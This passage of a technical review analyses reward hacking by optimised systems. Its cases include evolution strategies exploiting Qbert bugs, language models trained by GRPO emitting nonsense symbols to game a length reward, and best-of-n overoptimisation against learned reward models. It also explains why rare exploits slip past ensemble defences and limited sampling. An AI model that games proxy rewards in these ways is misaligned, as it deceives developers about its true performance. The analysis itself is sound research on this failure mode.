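The paper does not report how many runs found the bug, but the average score of 263,242 almost certainly comes from a network that found it. The network with the bug reportedly scored poorly in 22 of its 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions. Eight games of about 970,000 points and 22 of about 6,500 would give almost exactly the published average and spread. So in a typical game, this network did worse than the one that averaged 16,673.

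On this reading, one of the three canonical runs in the table found the bug. A standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of success per run would extend from under 1% to about 91%. The three runs were part of a larger set in which the team tried six numbers of parents (the copies whose noise enters the average), with three runs for each. The team does not report how many of the other runs found the bug.

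The exploit appears in the scores only at the later stage. A single copy might have found it earlier without changing the main network much. Each thousand generations took about 800,000 games, and the team says its runs lasted up to thousands of generations, so the search probably played at least several hundred thousand games before the exploit became established.

The search seems to have found the bug through a mix of gradual improvement and luck. Changing the colours of cubes earns points, so ordinary improvement leads towards completing the first level. The score doesn't favour the particular sequence that triggers the bug until a network happens to use it. After that, almost aimless jumping is enough to collect the points. Without a record of the earlier networks, nobody can tell how many changes separated ordinary play from the first use of the bug.

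The same method found a second Qbert exploit, in which the player jumps off the platform when next to an enemy. The enemy follows and dies, and the player repeats this instead of finishing the level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player loses a life by jumping but earns enough points to gain another. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, instead attribute the exploit to a known bug that stops the game from counting the player's death.

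### Comparing evolution with gradient training

Lehman and colleagues put the previous record for Qbert at around 24,000 points but do not say which agent or training method set it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not give scores for agents trained by conventional reinforcement learning, which uses gradients to adjust the weights after individual actions. They argue from watching the trained agents that evolution strategies behave differently from conventional reinforcement learning, and suggest that they can explore better on some problems.

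The jump from 24,000 to nearly a million is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the comparison is not fair. The higher figure is the score in a good game, and the network's average was about a quarter of it. The time limit also determines how many points the bug yields.

The training conditions also favoured exploits. The Freiburg team used the full game score, whereas some reinforcement-learning systems clip rewards so that a large gain counts no more than a small one. The team also let each training game continue after the player lost a life, so that networks could learn strategies spanning several lives. The trick of jumping off with an enemy would earn much less if training games stopped at the first death.

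Even the comparison between the two evolution strategies is weak evidence about which is better at finding the Qbert bug. If both were equally good at finding it and only one of the six runs in the table did, there would be an even chance that the run used the canonical strategy. A fair test of evolution against gradient training would need many runs of each, with the same amount of play, time limit, and treatment of rewards and lives.

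Results on other games are evidence against any general claim that evolution explores better. In Seaquest, most runs settled on a strategy in which the submarine sat at the bottom of the sea, fired left and right, and soon ran out of oxygen. Gradient training can also find loopholes in games, as OpenAI's boat race shows.

### What a list of exploits leaves out

A collection of successful exploits cannot give a discovery rate, because researchers have little reason to write about runs in which nothing odd happened. Twenty reports of the same kind of bug could come from 40 runs that each had an even chance of finding it, or from 20,000 runs that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance.

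Lehman and colleagues gathered their anecdotes by writing to mailing lists for researchers in the field. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 as a collection of "greatest hits". Some of these describe legitimate solutions or parallels with biology instead of exploits. First-hand accounts are good evidence that the exploits happened, but this selection favours memorable ones.

Many exploits that researchers find go unreported. Lehman and colleagues explain that scientists usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. Researchers may miss other exploits. A lens more than 20 metres thick and a supposed carbon structure with all its atoms at a single point were easy to spot, but a flaw that raised a walking robot's score by 5% and left its gait looking normal could go unnoticed for years. The true number of exploits could therefore be much higher than the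 number published, even if the chance of finding any particular flaw is low.

Listed exploits are also likely to be the easier ones to find. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici saw a similar effect in legitimate behaviour when they evolved small wheeled robots to drive towards a light. They expected a well-known design that steers by subtle turns, but many robots spun their way to the light. Spinning occupied an extremely large part of the space of possible controllers, while the expected design occupied a tiny part. If flaws vary in the same way in how much of the search space they occupy, evolved exploits will mostly come from the large ones and reveal little about how long a search takes to find a small one.

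Lehman and colleagues argue that surprises are common in digital evolution, and the variety of systems in their collection makes this plausible. They propose a survey of how often researchers experience them, but measuring how long search takes to find a particular flaw requires repeated runs and a count of the runs that fail to find it.

Richard Lenski and colleagues ran repeated trials of this kind in a study of complex features, though their target was a useful ability, not a flaw. They evolved populations of small self-copying programs and checked whether any program could tell if two 32-bit numbers were equal. About half of the populations evolved this ability. The researchers also traced the ancestors of the successful programs and found harmful mutations along some of the paths. In two cases, a mutation halved the program's fitness but allowed a later mutation to complete the function.

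## Why noisy populations lose narrow peaks

A search can lose an exploit to mutation soon after finding it. In the simple (1,λ) algorithm, this happens when a generation contains no exact copy of the parent. A large population can also lose its best solution, even though that solution leaves the most offspring. If nearly every copying error ruins the solution, most of its offspring will be worse than their parent, and a slightly inferior solution that tolerates errors can crowd it out. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, because the winner occupies a lower but broader peak. This effect influences whether a search keeps an exploit, but has little bearing on how soon the search first finds one.

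### Fitness times copying fidelity

Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, explain the effect with a model of two competing types. A type's fitness f is the number of offspring each member leaves per generation. Its copying fidelity Q is the fraction of those offspring that still belong to the type. Each member therefore leaves fQ offspring of its own type, and after t generations the type has grown by a factor of (fQ)ᵗ. For types 1 and 2, this gives

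ratio of type 1 to type 2 = starting ratio × (f₁Q₁ / f₂Q₂)ᵗ.

The type with the larger product of fitness and fidelity takes over, whatever the starting numbers. The formula leaves out mutation from one type to the other. If some of type 1's mutants become type 2, type 2 never dies out completely, but type 1 still disappears if its product is smaller.

Fidelity depends on how many sites in the genome are sensitive, meaning that any change there destroys the type. If each site mutates with probability u, a type with L sensitive sites has a fidelity of (1 − u)ᴸ. Suppose a narrow peak has a fitness of 12 and 100 sensitive sites, while a broad one has a fitness of 10 and 50 sensitive sites. Fitness times fidelity is the same for both when 12(1 − u)¹⁰⁰ = 10(1 − u)⁵⁰, or (1 − u)⁵⁰ = 10/12, which gives a mutation rate of about 0.36% per site.

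| Mutation rate per site | Narrow peak, f × Q | Broad peak, f × Q | After 20 generations from equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.9 | 9.5 | Narrow leads by 14 to 1 |
| 0.36% | 8.3 | 8.3 | About equal |
| 1% | 4.4 | 6.1 | Broad leads by 600 to 1 |

Extra height helps the narrow peak little, because the crossover rate, roughly ln(f₁/f₂) / (L₁ − L₂), grows only with the logarithm of the peak's height. If the narrow peak were ten times as high, with a fitness of 120, the crossover rate would rise from 0.36% to about 4.8%.

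The narrow type fades gradually as the mutation rate approaches the crossover. In one of Bull and colleagues' examples, the narrow, fitter type leaves three offspring to the other type's two but mutates twice as often. Its share of the population falls linearly as the mutation rate rises, reaching 20% when 40% of its offspring are mutants and zero when 50% are.

A population can also skip a peak. Bull and colleagues simulated a genome of 40 sites in which fitness falls in steps as mutations accumulate. As they raised the mutation rate, the population moved from the first level, the perfect genome, straight to the third, with 5 to 14 mutations. The second level, with 1 to 4 mutations, was fitter than the third but too narrow to hold the population.

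A high mutation rate favours broad peaks over narrow ones, regardless of true reward. This protects the designers if the flaw in the proxy reward is a narrow peak and honest behaviour is a broad one, but it can also replace a narrow honest solution with a broad flaw. In CoastRunners, for example, if racing well requires more exact steering than circling the lagoon does, a high mutation rate would make the boat even more likely to circle.

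### Competitions between self-copying programs

Claus Wilke and colleagues tested the prediction in 2001 with small computer programs that copy themselves and compete for processor time. They evolved pairs of programs from a common ancestor, one at a low mutation rate and the other at a high one. The low-rate program was fitter. They then made the two compete at a range of mutation rates, starting with equal shares of the population. In every pair, the less fit program won once the mutation rate was high enough. That threshold ranged from 0.88 to 3.66 mutations per copied genome and averaged about 1.4.

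Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005) repeated these competitions with twelve pairs in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* and confirmed the effect under the original conditions. But they found that the switching point depended partly on chance. The software gives programs random priorities at the start, and Wilke's team had used the same priorities in every competition for a given pair. When Comas and colleagues drew new priorities each time, the average switching point rose to about 2.0 mutations per genome. Of the eleven pairs that showed a clear pattern, eight had a higher switching point than in the original work.

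The two teams also found that population size made little difference, but their smallest populations were fairly large. Comas and colleagues tried sizes from 250 to 10,000. Aston, Channon and colleagues (2013), in *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size*, simulated smaller populations on a landscape with two peaks. The narrow peak was 15 high and extended two mutations from its top, while the broad one was 10 high and extended five. Small populations lost the narrow peak at much lower mutation rates than large ones, and size mattered most below about 100 individuals. One likely reason is that a small population has only a few perfect copies of its best solution and can lose them all by chance.

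In both the competitions and the simulations, the narrow type made up half of the population at the start, so the results cannot be used to estimate how long a search would take to find a narrow peak.

### The same peak with different genes

Mutation changes genes, but selection acts on the traits those genes produce. A peak that is narrow in traits could therefore be fairly broad in genes. Mehra and Hintze (2024) separated the two kinds of width in *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy*.

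Mehra and Hintze simulated organisms with 20 traits, each either 0 or 1. The higher peak was a single combination of traits with a fitness of 1, and its neighbours usually had a fitness of 0.5. The lower peak, ten traits away, had a fitness between 0.6 and 0.9, and fitness declined gradually over four mutations away from it. Half of each population started on each peak. After up to 10,000 generations, they recorded which peak the population had abandoned. They ran each condition 10,000 times.

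In the first test, raising the fitness of the peak's neighbours in steps from 0.1 to 0.9 allowed populations to hold the higher peak at higher mutation rates, which is the expected effect of a wider peak.

In another experiment, Mehra and Hintze left both peaks unchanged and altered only how genes determined traits. Each organism had 20 genes and a table of weights that set how strongly each gene influenced each trait. A trait was 1 if the weighted sum of its genes was positive and 0 otherwise, so many different genomes could produce the same traits. Before the competition, they used a separate search to reduce how many genes affected each trait and how many traits each gene affected, without changing the traits. The altered organisms could hold the higher peak at higher mutation rates than the unaltered ones could. Increasing the number of links between genes and traits had the opposite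 effect.

The experiment shows that the width of a peak depends on the encoding as well as on the reward. It does not show that populations would simplify their own genomes in this way, because the preparatory search was not a model of evolution. The distinction between encoding and reward also matters for neural networks, where the reward depends on the outputs but some searches mutate the weights.

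### Averaging the reward over noisy weights

Evolution strategies like the one that found the Qbert bug score only noisy copies of a network, not the network itself, so the search improves the average score of the copies.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, write this average as

F_σ(θ) = the average of F(θ + σε) over random noise ε.

Here θ is the list of weights, F is the reward, ε contains an independent draw from a standard normal distribution for each weight, and σ sets the size of the noise. If the strategy multiplies each copy's ε by that copy's reward, averages the products and divides by σ, the expected value is exactly the slope of F_σ.

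If reward is zero everywhere off a peak, the average reward of copies made from the peak is its height times the fraction of copies that stay on it. This is again the product of fitness and copying fidelity.

For a smooth peak, the loss of height has a simple formula. Suppose the reward at distance r from the top is h × exp(−r²/2w²), where h is the height and w the width. In one dimension, multiplying this curve by the bell curve of the noise gives another bell curve. Its area, and hence the average reward at the top, is h × w/√(w² + σ²). The noise is independent in each dimension, so with d dimensions the fractions multiply:

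fraction of height kept = (w² / (w² + σ²))^(d/2).

When w = σ and d = 20, this is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one part in a thousand.

| Width of peak | 1 dimension | 20 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = σ | 71% | 0.1% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹ |
| w = 5σ | 98% | 68% | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| w = 10σ | 99.5% | 91% | 0.7% |

Suppose an exploit in 20 dimensions gives ten times the reward of honest behaviour, but its peak is σ wide while the honest peak is 10σ wide. After averaging, the honest peak is about 93 times as high as the exploit's.

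Smoothing also widens the peak from w to √(w² + σ²), so the slope towards a narrow exploit extends further. But in many dimensions the slope is so slight that a modest number of copies would be unlikely to detect it.

The number d in this formula counts only the directions in which the reward changes, not all the weights. A weight, or a combination of weights, that has no effect on the reward has infinite width and does not reduce the peak's height. The strength of the filter therefore depends on how many directions affect the reward.

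### An experiment on short answers

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied this kind of search to all the weights of language models with up to eight billion of them. Each step of their algorithm works as follows:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add random noise of size σ to every weight of each copy.
2. Let each copy answer the training prompts, always choosing the most likely next token (a word or part of a word).
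3. Score each copy, then subtract the average score and divide by the standard deviation. Call the result z.
4. Multiply each copy's noise by its z, average over the copies, multiply by a step size α, and add the result to the central model's weights.

The third step limits the influence of any one copy. With 30 copies, z can't exceed about 5.4, however large the reward. In the main test of reward hacking, α was half of σ, so a single copy that found an exploit with a very high reward could move the centre only about 9% of the way towards itself. If the exploit didn't work at the new centre, the search would have to find it many more times.

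Qiu and colleagues also trained models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that makes above-average answers more likely. They used both methods to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion weights, to give short answers. The reward was

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|.

There were only two training prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, and its shortest correct answer was "8". The other asked whether penguins could fly if all birds could fly and penguins were birds, and its listed answer was "No". The reward depends only on length, so any single character earns full marks on the sum. Replying to both prompts with the same meaningless symbol loses only one point, on the penguin question.

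Both methods produced 30 answers per prompt at each step and ran for 1,000 steps, with four runs for each setting. For GRPO, Qiu and colleagues tried a penalty β on KL divergence, with β at zero and at ten values from 0.01 to 1. They tested the trained models on eight other short questions, such as the capital of France, with 20 sampled answers to each. The table shows the settings with an average reward above 0.85, and the ± values are standard deviations across runs.

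| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence from the original | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| Evolution strategy | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
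| Evolution strategy | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

The formula for R never gives a positive number, so these rewards must be on a different scale, which the paper does not explain. The KL figures are per-token estimates, so they are much smaller than the divergence of a whole answer.

With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsensical symbols in place of words. A larger penalty prevented this. The evolution strategy reached similar rewards without a penalty and without hacking, and its results varied far less between runs.

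The averages in this comparison leave out the runs that hacked the reward, and Qiu and colleagues do not report how many there were. The missing runs are probably the ones that strayed furthest, which may explain why GRPO's average divergence is lowest with no penalty. The evolution strategy had eight runs at the two settings in the table. Eight runs without hacking are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true hacking rate of up to about 31%.

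The result may also depend on how well the team tuned GRPO. They trained a smaller Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle where the player makes a target number from a few given numbers, and it reached 37.3% accuracy with the evolution strategy and 14.8% with GRPO. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, obtained 53.0% with the evolution strategy and 56.4% with GRPO on the same model and task. They suggest differences in the GRPO software, settings or evaluation as possible reasons.

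### Two explanations for the absence of hacking

Qiu and colleagues give two main reasons why their evolution strategy hacked the reward less than GRPO. One is that it has fewer chances to discover an exploit. GRPO introduces randomness at every token, so it has many chances to pick a single token that exploits the reward. The evolution strategy adds randomness only to the weights, and each noisy copy then always chooses its most likely token.

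Sampling answers could make a one-symbol exploit much easier to find. GRPO scored about 60,000 answers per run. If the original model had a one-in-10,000 chance of answering with a certain nonsense symbol, GRPO would sample that answer about six times per run even without learning. A noisy copy gives the same answer only if its noise makes the symbol more likely than every alternative.

However, noise in the weights does not always make discovery harder. Ba and colleagues prove that one sample from each of several different policies is at least as likely to include a correct answer as the same number of samples from a single policy with the same average success rate. The proof also holds if "correct answer" means an exploit. For example, if one of 30 copies always produces the exploit and the others never do, one sample from each copy is certain to include it. Thirty samples from a single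 policy with a one-in-30 chance would include it only about 64% of the time. So if the evolution strategy is less likely to discover the exploit, it must be because its copies have a lower average chance of producing it.

The other reason concerns whether the search keeps a narrow peak after finding it. Qiu and colleagues argue that the evolution strategy improves a whole distribution of solutions, and that a hacked solution usually has poor neighbours. Joel Lehman, Jay Chen and colleagues had found some support for the general idea in 2018. In their tests with a network of about 167,000 weights, an evolution strategy produced networks that withstood changes to their weights better than networks from a method that improved a single network.

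Qiu and colleagues also hypothesise that noise in the weights smooths a jagged reward, which makes the search more stable. They say this still needs direct evidence.

### A narrow output can be broad in weight space

The argument about neighbours depends on hacked solutions being narrow in weight space. An answer that consists of one nonsense symbol is a tiny part of the output space, but the region of weights that produces it could be very broad. Each noisy copy outputs the token with the highest score, so it still produces the symbol unless the noise puts another token's score above the symbol's.

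Suppose the weight noise shifts the symbol's lead by a random amount with standard deviation s. About 84% of the noisy copies still produce the symbol if the lead is s, and about 98% do if it is 2s. To a first approximation, only one direction in weight space matters, the one that reduces the lead, so the exploit behaves more like the one-dimensional column of the smoothing table than like the other columns. An evolution strategy that had found the symbol would tend to increase the symbol's lead, because a larger lead lets more copies earn the reward.

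A longer exploit can be much more fragile. Suppose it needs 20 exact tokens, each with a lead of s, and the noise affects each lead independently. Then only about 3% of the copies would reproduce the whole sequence. If each lead were 3s, about 97% would. Weight noise therefore removes long sequences whose tokens have small leads, whether they are exploits or honest answers.

One could test the retention argument directly by taking the GRPO models that produced nonsense symbols, adding noise of the size that the evolution strategy used, and measuring how much of their reward they kept. If they kept nearly all of it, smoothing could not explain why the evolution strategy avoided the exploit, and the difference would have to come from discovery. If hacking appeared when the noisy copies sampled their tokens at random, that would also point to discovery. Qiu and colleagues report neither test.

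### How far each method moves the weights

Later measurements on ordinary tasks give a rough idea of how strong the smoothing is. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) used each method to train a model with about four billion weights on Countdown and three other tasks in turn. After Countdown, the distance between the trained and original weights was 87.28 for the evolution strategy and 1.00 for GRPO. After all four tasks, the distances were 173.00 and 1.84. The two methods still reached similar accuracy.

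Almost all of the evolution strategy's movement was a random walk. In directions that do not affect the reward, the z scores are unrelated to the noise, so each step adds random movement that never cancels out completely. Hoy and colleagues derive the expected distance D after T steps with N copies and d weights:

D² = α²dT/N.

With α = 0.00075, four billion weights and 30 copies, this gives a distance of about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. Both match the measured distances almost exactly.

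This also explains how such a crude search can train a model with billions of weights. Hoy and colleagues cite Qiyao Liang and colleagues, who found that the reward in fine-tuning curves in only a few directions. The search needs to make progress only in those directions, and can drift in the others without affecting performance on the task. Consistent with this, models on the straight line between the GRPO and evolution strategy solutions performed about as well as the two solutions themselves.

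The same flatness weakens the case for smoothing as a defence against exploits. At σ = 0.0015, each noisy copy lies about 95 units from the centre, compared with the one unit GRPO moved to learn Countdown. But that distance is spread over four billion directions, with noise of only about 0.0015 in each. If a solution's reward peak were one unit wide in every direction that affected it, there would have to be nearly 900,000 such directions for the noise to cut the peak to 37% of its original height. This comparison is rough because the width comes from how far GRPO moved on an honest task, and an exploit could be much narrower. Still, if rewards depend on few directions, noise of this size would remove only an unusually fragile exploit.

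### Forgetting

A model that avoids an exploit can still lose abilities its designers value. Abdi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. The evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had, and they attribute the loss to this movement. However, they measured only one earlier ability.

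Hoy and colleagues found more mixed results. After the four tasks, the evolution strategy lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. On an instruction-following test, the model's score rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

The low KL divergences in the short-answer experiment suggest that the evolution strategy keeps a model's outputs close to the original. In another test, it changed the outputs on the first task slightly less than GRPO, by 0.21 nats against 0.38, but its later training affected unrelated tasks more. Training on mathematics shifted the answers to chemistry questions by an average of 0.62 nats, compared with 0.01 for GRPO. These effects varied greatly between runs.

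Ba and colleagues dispute that large weight changes must cause forgetting. They report that the improvement on the trained task comes from a small set of larger weight changes, and that with suitable settings the model keeps most of its other abilities. They attribute the earlier losses mainly to overfitting on small training sets. Abdi's and Hoy's teams used 200 training examples per task. The short-answer experiment used two examples, so it is a weak basis for predicting how much an evolution strategy would hack its reward, or forget, in a full-sized training run.

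## Best-of-n sampling against a learned reward model

The short-answer experiment scored answers with a formula. No formula can measure whether an answer is helpful or well written, so developers often train a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model's score serves as the proxy reward.

The simplest search against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a fixed policy, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. The scores do not affect which answers are drawn.

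### Where a reward model's errors come from

Developers usually start with a trained language model and replace its last layer, which scores possible next words, with one that gives a single number for the whole answer. They then collect comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, links these choices to the scores r:

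chance of preferring answer a to answer b = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).

A response that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead raises that to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Some errors come from the people making the choices. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human judges usually agree with each other 60–75% of the time. Other errors arise when a reward model extends a pattern too far. If the longer answer was usually the better one in the comparisons, the model may give high scores to very long answers that nobody wants. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give this example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and report seeing optimised policies write very long answers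 where short ones would have been better.

The comparisons used to train the reward model usually contain answers sampled from the policy, and therefore often miss its rare behaviours. A set of 100,000 comparisons contains 200,000 answers, so a behaviour with a hit probability of one in a million has only an 18% chance of appearing in it. If the behaviour doesn't appear, its score depends entirely on how the reward model generalises from other answers.

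### The cost in samples and in nats

The KL divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula. Rank all possible answers by score, and let u be the fraction of the policy's answers that score below a given one. For a single sample, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n samples, the probability density of u is nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹), which is ln n plus n − 1 times the average of ln u. For the best of n samples, ln u averages −1/n, which gives

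KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This assumes that no two answers tie and that no single answer is very common. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general the formula is an upper bound. For example, if a policy has only two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with n.

| Samples n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of finding a one-in-a-million exploit |
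|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.1% |
| 12,500 | 8.4 | 1.2% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 5.8% |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 63% |
| 3 million | 13.9 | 95% |

An exploit that appears once in a million samples takes a million samples to find on average, but best-of-n sampling with a million samples has a KL divergence of only about 12.8 nats from the base policy. Increasing n from 60,000 to a million adds less than three nats, although it takes about 17 times as many samples.

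Computing time limits how many answers per prompt an experiment can sample. Coste and colleagues stopped at 12,500. Generating and scoring that many for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100, a processor common in AI research. At that rate, a million answers would take about 56 processor-hours per prompt.

Best-of-n also has to find the exploit again for each prompt, because the policy never changes. With 12,500 samples for each of 1,000 prompts, an exploit that appears once in a million samples would turn up on about 12 prompts. Even if it ruined all 12 answers, the average true reward would barely change.

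### A large model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how true reward changes as a search pushes the proxy higher. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with six billion weights in place of people. Its score, which they call the gold reward, served as the true reward. The experiment went as follows:

1. Sample pairs of answers from a language model and label the one with the higher true reward as better.
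2. Train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on these labels.
3. Optimise answers against one of the smaller models, with either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.
4. Score the results with the large model.

The policies were language models with 1.2 or 6 billion weights, already trained to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues did the reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that limits how much each update changes the policy.

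With both methods, the true reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward went on rising. This is called overoptimisation. The curves have simple forms when written in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β ln d).

The true reward is zero for the original policy. The constant α controls the early rise and β controls the later decline, and both differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 samples, and that curve correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

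For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the true reward peaks at 1.25, at 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples. At 60,000 samples, over 40 times as many, it is still 1.16, only 7% below the peak.

Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so the true reward peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because its true reward started higher, but that reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

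These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. On a single prompt, the true reward can rise and fall sharply as the number of samples grows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer selected from 10 samples was "A sponge", with a true reward of 0.48. From 100 to 1,000 samples, the selected answer was about tornadoes, with a true reward of −0.34. At 30,000 samples, it was about potholes, with a true reward of 0.55, so the large model scored a wrong answer above the right one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not capture the difference between this model's scores and what people want.

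### Why the two methods differ at the same KL divergence

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, and its true reward also peaked at a larger divergence. In best-of-n, the chance of returning an answer depends only on how likely the policy is to write it and where its score ranks, so all of the divergence comes from favouring higher scores. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in many small steps, and some of these changes add divergence without affecting the reward, such as a different choice between two equally good phrases.

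The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of samples in best-of-n, while in PPO without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Most of Coste and colleagues' PPO runs stayed below 150 nats, which would correspond to about 10⁶⁵ samples by the best-of-n formula. The comparison is loose because they calculated the divergence differently for PPO, but it shows that training can reach policies far beyond the range of best-of-n.

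Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how much two methods have optimised. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning look much more alike when plotted by proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak of true reward.

In their main experiments they trained without a KL penalty. When they added one, the true reward at any given KL divergence stayed the same, but the policy stopped moving away from its starting point sooner, so the penalty had the same effect as ending training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

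### Common errors and rare flaws

Some of the gap between proxy and true reward is unavoidable. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. On average, the fraction of each extra point of proxy reward that is real is

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

If the variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward, and the rest is noise. The true reward rises with the proxy however strong the selection, so noise of this kind can't explain the decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a result that a rise and then a decline in true reward is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n, but this example shows that the result can't hold for every proxy.

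Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons, where the patterns the proxy learned no longer hold. If the decline on typical prompts has begun by 1,000 samples, the errors responsible must be fairly common, because 1,000 samples rarely include an error whose probability per sample is far below one in a thousand.

The curves are therefore weak evidence about rare flaws. Even the largest experiment, with 60,000 samples per prompt, would miss a one-in-a-million exploit on 94% of prompts. Gao and colleagues also caution against extrapolating their results, but their concern is that more capable models might deliberately manipulate the proxy.

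Best-of-n tests of defences can also miss rare flaws. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, with different random starting points and data orders, and scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores. An exploit then works only if all five models overrate it. With this method, true reward did not decline for up to 12,500 samples, even when they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. Averaging the five scores did not prevent a decline with mislabelled data, since one very high score can raise the average. But the five models shared their training data and started from the same language model, so they could also share a flaw. If answers that exploit it were rare, 12,500 samples would be unlikely to include one.

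### How much search the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the true reward of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

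σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2sM)).

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and s is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt.

The limit from K would apply even to a perfect judge, because very good answers are rare and favouring them increases divergence. The limit from M arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and, in this model, give no information about any others. Aouad and colleagues also construct a proxy that comes within a constant factor of the combined limit.

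They conclude that K should be about ln(sM), since a smaller value wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. By the best-of-n formula, this is about 2.7 × sM samples. If there are 100,000 comparisons (M) and 1% of them are relevant to a typical prompt (s), K is about 6.9 nats, or about 2,700 samples.

To test the rule, they used a reward model with 70 billion weights as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on M comparisons, where M ranged from 600 to 300,000. They then measured the peak true reward of best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(ln M) plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the data from this proxy could not distinguish it from the √(ln M) curve. Results from the larger proxies favoured √(ln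 M) when those proxies were trained on accurate labels.

Under this rule, the benefit of extra data grows slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. The main difference from the earlier work is that developers could use the size of their dataset to estimate how much optimisation is worthwhile, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves require measurements of the true reward.

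However, the theorem sets a ceiling on the true reward but does not predict a decline. With the proxy that Aouad and colleagues construct, searching past the ceiling does not lower the true reward. They also model the rewards of different answers as unrelated, which leaves out flaws where one mistaken pattern raises the scores of many answers.

### Errors with heavy tails

These calculations assume normal distributions, in which very large values are extremely rare. The results change if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. The Pareto distribution in the planted-peak theorems is heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

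Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the original policy, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the original policy as close to zero as you like. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy earns almost no more of it on average than the original policy does, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart.

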